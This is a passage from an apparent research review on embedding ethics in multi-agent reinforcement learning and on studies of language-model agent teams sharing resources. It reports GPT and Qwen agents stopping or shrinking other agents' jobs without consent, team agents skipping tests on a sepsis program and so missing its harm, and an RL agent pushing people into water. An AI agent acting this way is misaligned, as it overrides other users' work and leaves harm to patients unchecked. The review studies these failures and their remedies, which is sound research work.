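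The gap was wider in a second version, which limited how much wood an agent could cut. The agent with the whole-episode score exceeded its one-violation budget in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. Each result comes from three training runs, and one run in the wood-cutting version collapsed.

These results are weaker evidence against ethical embedding than they appear in the table. The fixed weight in the table was 0.1, which gave the agent a penalty of 1 per kill, while the researchers estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5 in game reward. Embedding would use a weight large enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain from killing. At the strictest weights Singh and colleagues tried, violations nearly disappeared and the average game reward fell to about 31, compared with 37 without penalties. The whole-episode score did no better than fixed weights at these strict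 settings. It is useful for a designer who tolerates a limited number of violations, because a fixed weight cannot express such a limit.

Their evaluation method applies more widely. In the majority version of the gathering game, for example, an agent died in about 40 of the 2,000 runs, and the average returns that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues compare do not show whether those runs had anything in common. A designer could report the worst tenth of runs for each agent. The whole-episode score would be harder to adopt, because the agent has to observe how many violations it has already committed, and ethical embedding adds nothing to the state.

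### When incentives, partners or contexts change

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025), two of the same researchers argue that ethical behaviour should be a disposition, meaning a stable habit that persists when incentives, partners or contexts change. They object that fixed rules work poorly in new situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit its flaws. They propose testing agents by reversing the incentives or replacing the partners after training and measuring how much of the ethical behaviour remains, but they did not run these tests.

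Removing the ethical reward changes the behavior of an agent trained in an ethical environment only if the agent is still learning. An agent that has stopped learning no longer uses its rewards, so its behavior stays the same. If an agent keeps learning in the prisoner's dilemma without the ethical reward, its gain from cooperating is $-1 - q$. This is negative whatever its partner does, so the agent returns to defecting.

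An ethical policy that is dominant remains an agent's best choice when its partners are replaced, but a policy that is only the agent's part of a Nash equilibrium may not.

A change in the payoffs can undo the guarantee even if the ethical reward stays the same. If an unethical act brings an individual gain of $G$ and an ethical loss of $L$, and an outsider offers a bonus $b$ for it, the weight needed on the ethical reward rises from $G/L$ to $(G+b)/L$. In the prisoner's dilemma with a weight of 2.01, a bonus of 0.02 for defecting against a cooperator is enough to undo the guarantee. The smallest sufficient weight is therefore the least robust, and a designer who expects payoffs to change should add a margin to it.

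The designer can reply that the ethical reward is meant to stay. Traffic fines are not a failure just because some people would speed without them. The designer also does not control outsiders' agents, and so has no access to their dispositions. This is a good reply for a place where agents act, such as a market or a shared road, but it is weaker for an environment used for training. Mayoral-Macau describes third parties who use the environment to train their agents, and names robotics as a long-term goal. A robot trained in simulation will act where nobody gives it the ethical reward, and its owner may train it further on something else.

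Building an ethical disposition into the agent also has problems. Ghasemi and Crowley favour penalising an agent for straying from a template of virtuous behaviour. They describe an earlier experiment, inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, in which an agent chose the honest action more often as this penalty grew, at various probabilities of arrest. But the penalty is again a number subtracted from a reward, and the agent's owner sets its size. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether ethical guidance can avoid being reduced to a single number. Agents designed to be ethical also do not always behave better. In the simulated bridge from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, an agent built to act on explicit moral reasons occasionally pushed people into the water and rescued significantly fewer people than the agent trained in the ethical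 environment.

Persistence is not always desirable either, since a habit that survives a bad change in incentives may also survive an attempt to correct it. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) presents two learning algorithms designed to adapt when the ethical reward changes, because moral standards change over time. The paper tests them on agents that share energy in a small neighbourhood, where an agent that kept its old behaviour after such a change would count as a failure.

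No study of ethical embedding appears to have removed the ethical reward after training or added an untrained agent to a trained group. Both tests would need few resources, since the trained agents and the environments already exist.

### Language-model agents in groups

Agents built on language models have usually been trained before they enter the environment. A reward there affects them only if someone trains them further or describes the reward in their instructions. The following studies don't test ethical embedding, but they show how groups of trained agents respond when the setting changes.

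*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each serving a different user and drawing on one shared resource, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one environment, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value when the agents could message each other and 7% when they could not, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

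Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a reward for total value would encourage it. A designer who thinks it is wrong would need to penalize it separately.

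Different changes worked in different environments:

- **Computing budget:** adding a lead agent, with no jobs of its own and instructions to rank jobs by value, raised teams of four and eight above the coordinator.
- **Clinic:** agents booked urgent patients into a full calendar. Stricter instructions, including one not to fob off urgent patients with alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3%.
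- **Group orders and bookings:** the researchers reran episodes in which the team had ignored one user's request. A platform rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% of them for Opus 5, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

The checkout rule is the closest of these to environment design because it changes what agents can do rather than what they are told. It also has a practical advantage over a lead agent, because nobody has to be appointed.

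The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had a common goal, so no agent could gain at another's expense. A manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible in the test data. The researchers compared how many cases the team's program caught with how many a single agent's program caught.

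Teams did worse than single agents on the sepsis task, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and by 1 to 36 points for the others. The gap did not consistently grow with capability. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker for the recommender.

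Neither peer review nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not close the gap. This suggests that giving every agent the same ethical rewards may also fail, although an instruction is not a reward, and these agents were not learning from either.

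Treating agents differently also helped in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete with shared resources. Agents built on the model Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when every agent in a group saw a different number, 6.00 when they saw no number, and 5.12 when the whole group saw the same number. The overall share of requests for one option was about the same whether the numbers were common or different, but requests were better spread within each group when the numbers were different. Agents built on Haiku all chose the same option in every condition.

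This resembles the problem of the two drivers, which no ethical weight could solve. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, so a designer could instead include a distinct label in each agent's observations.
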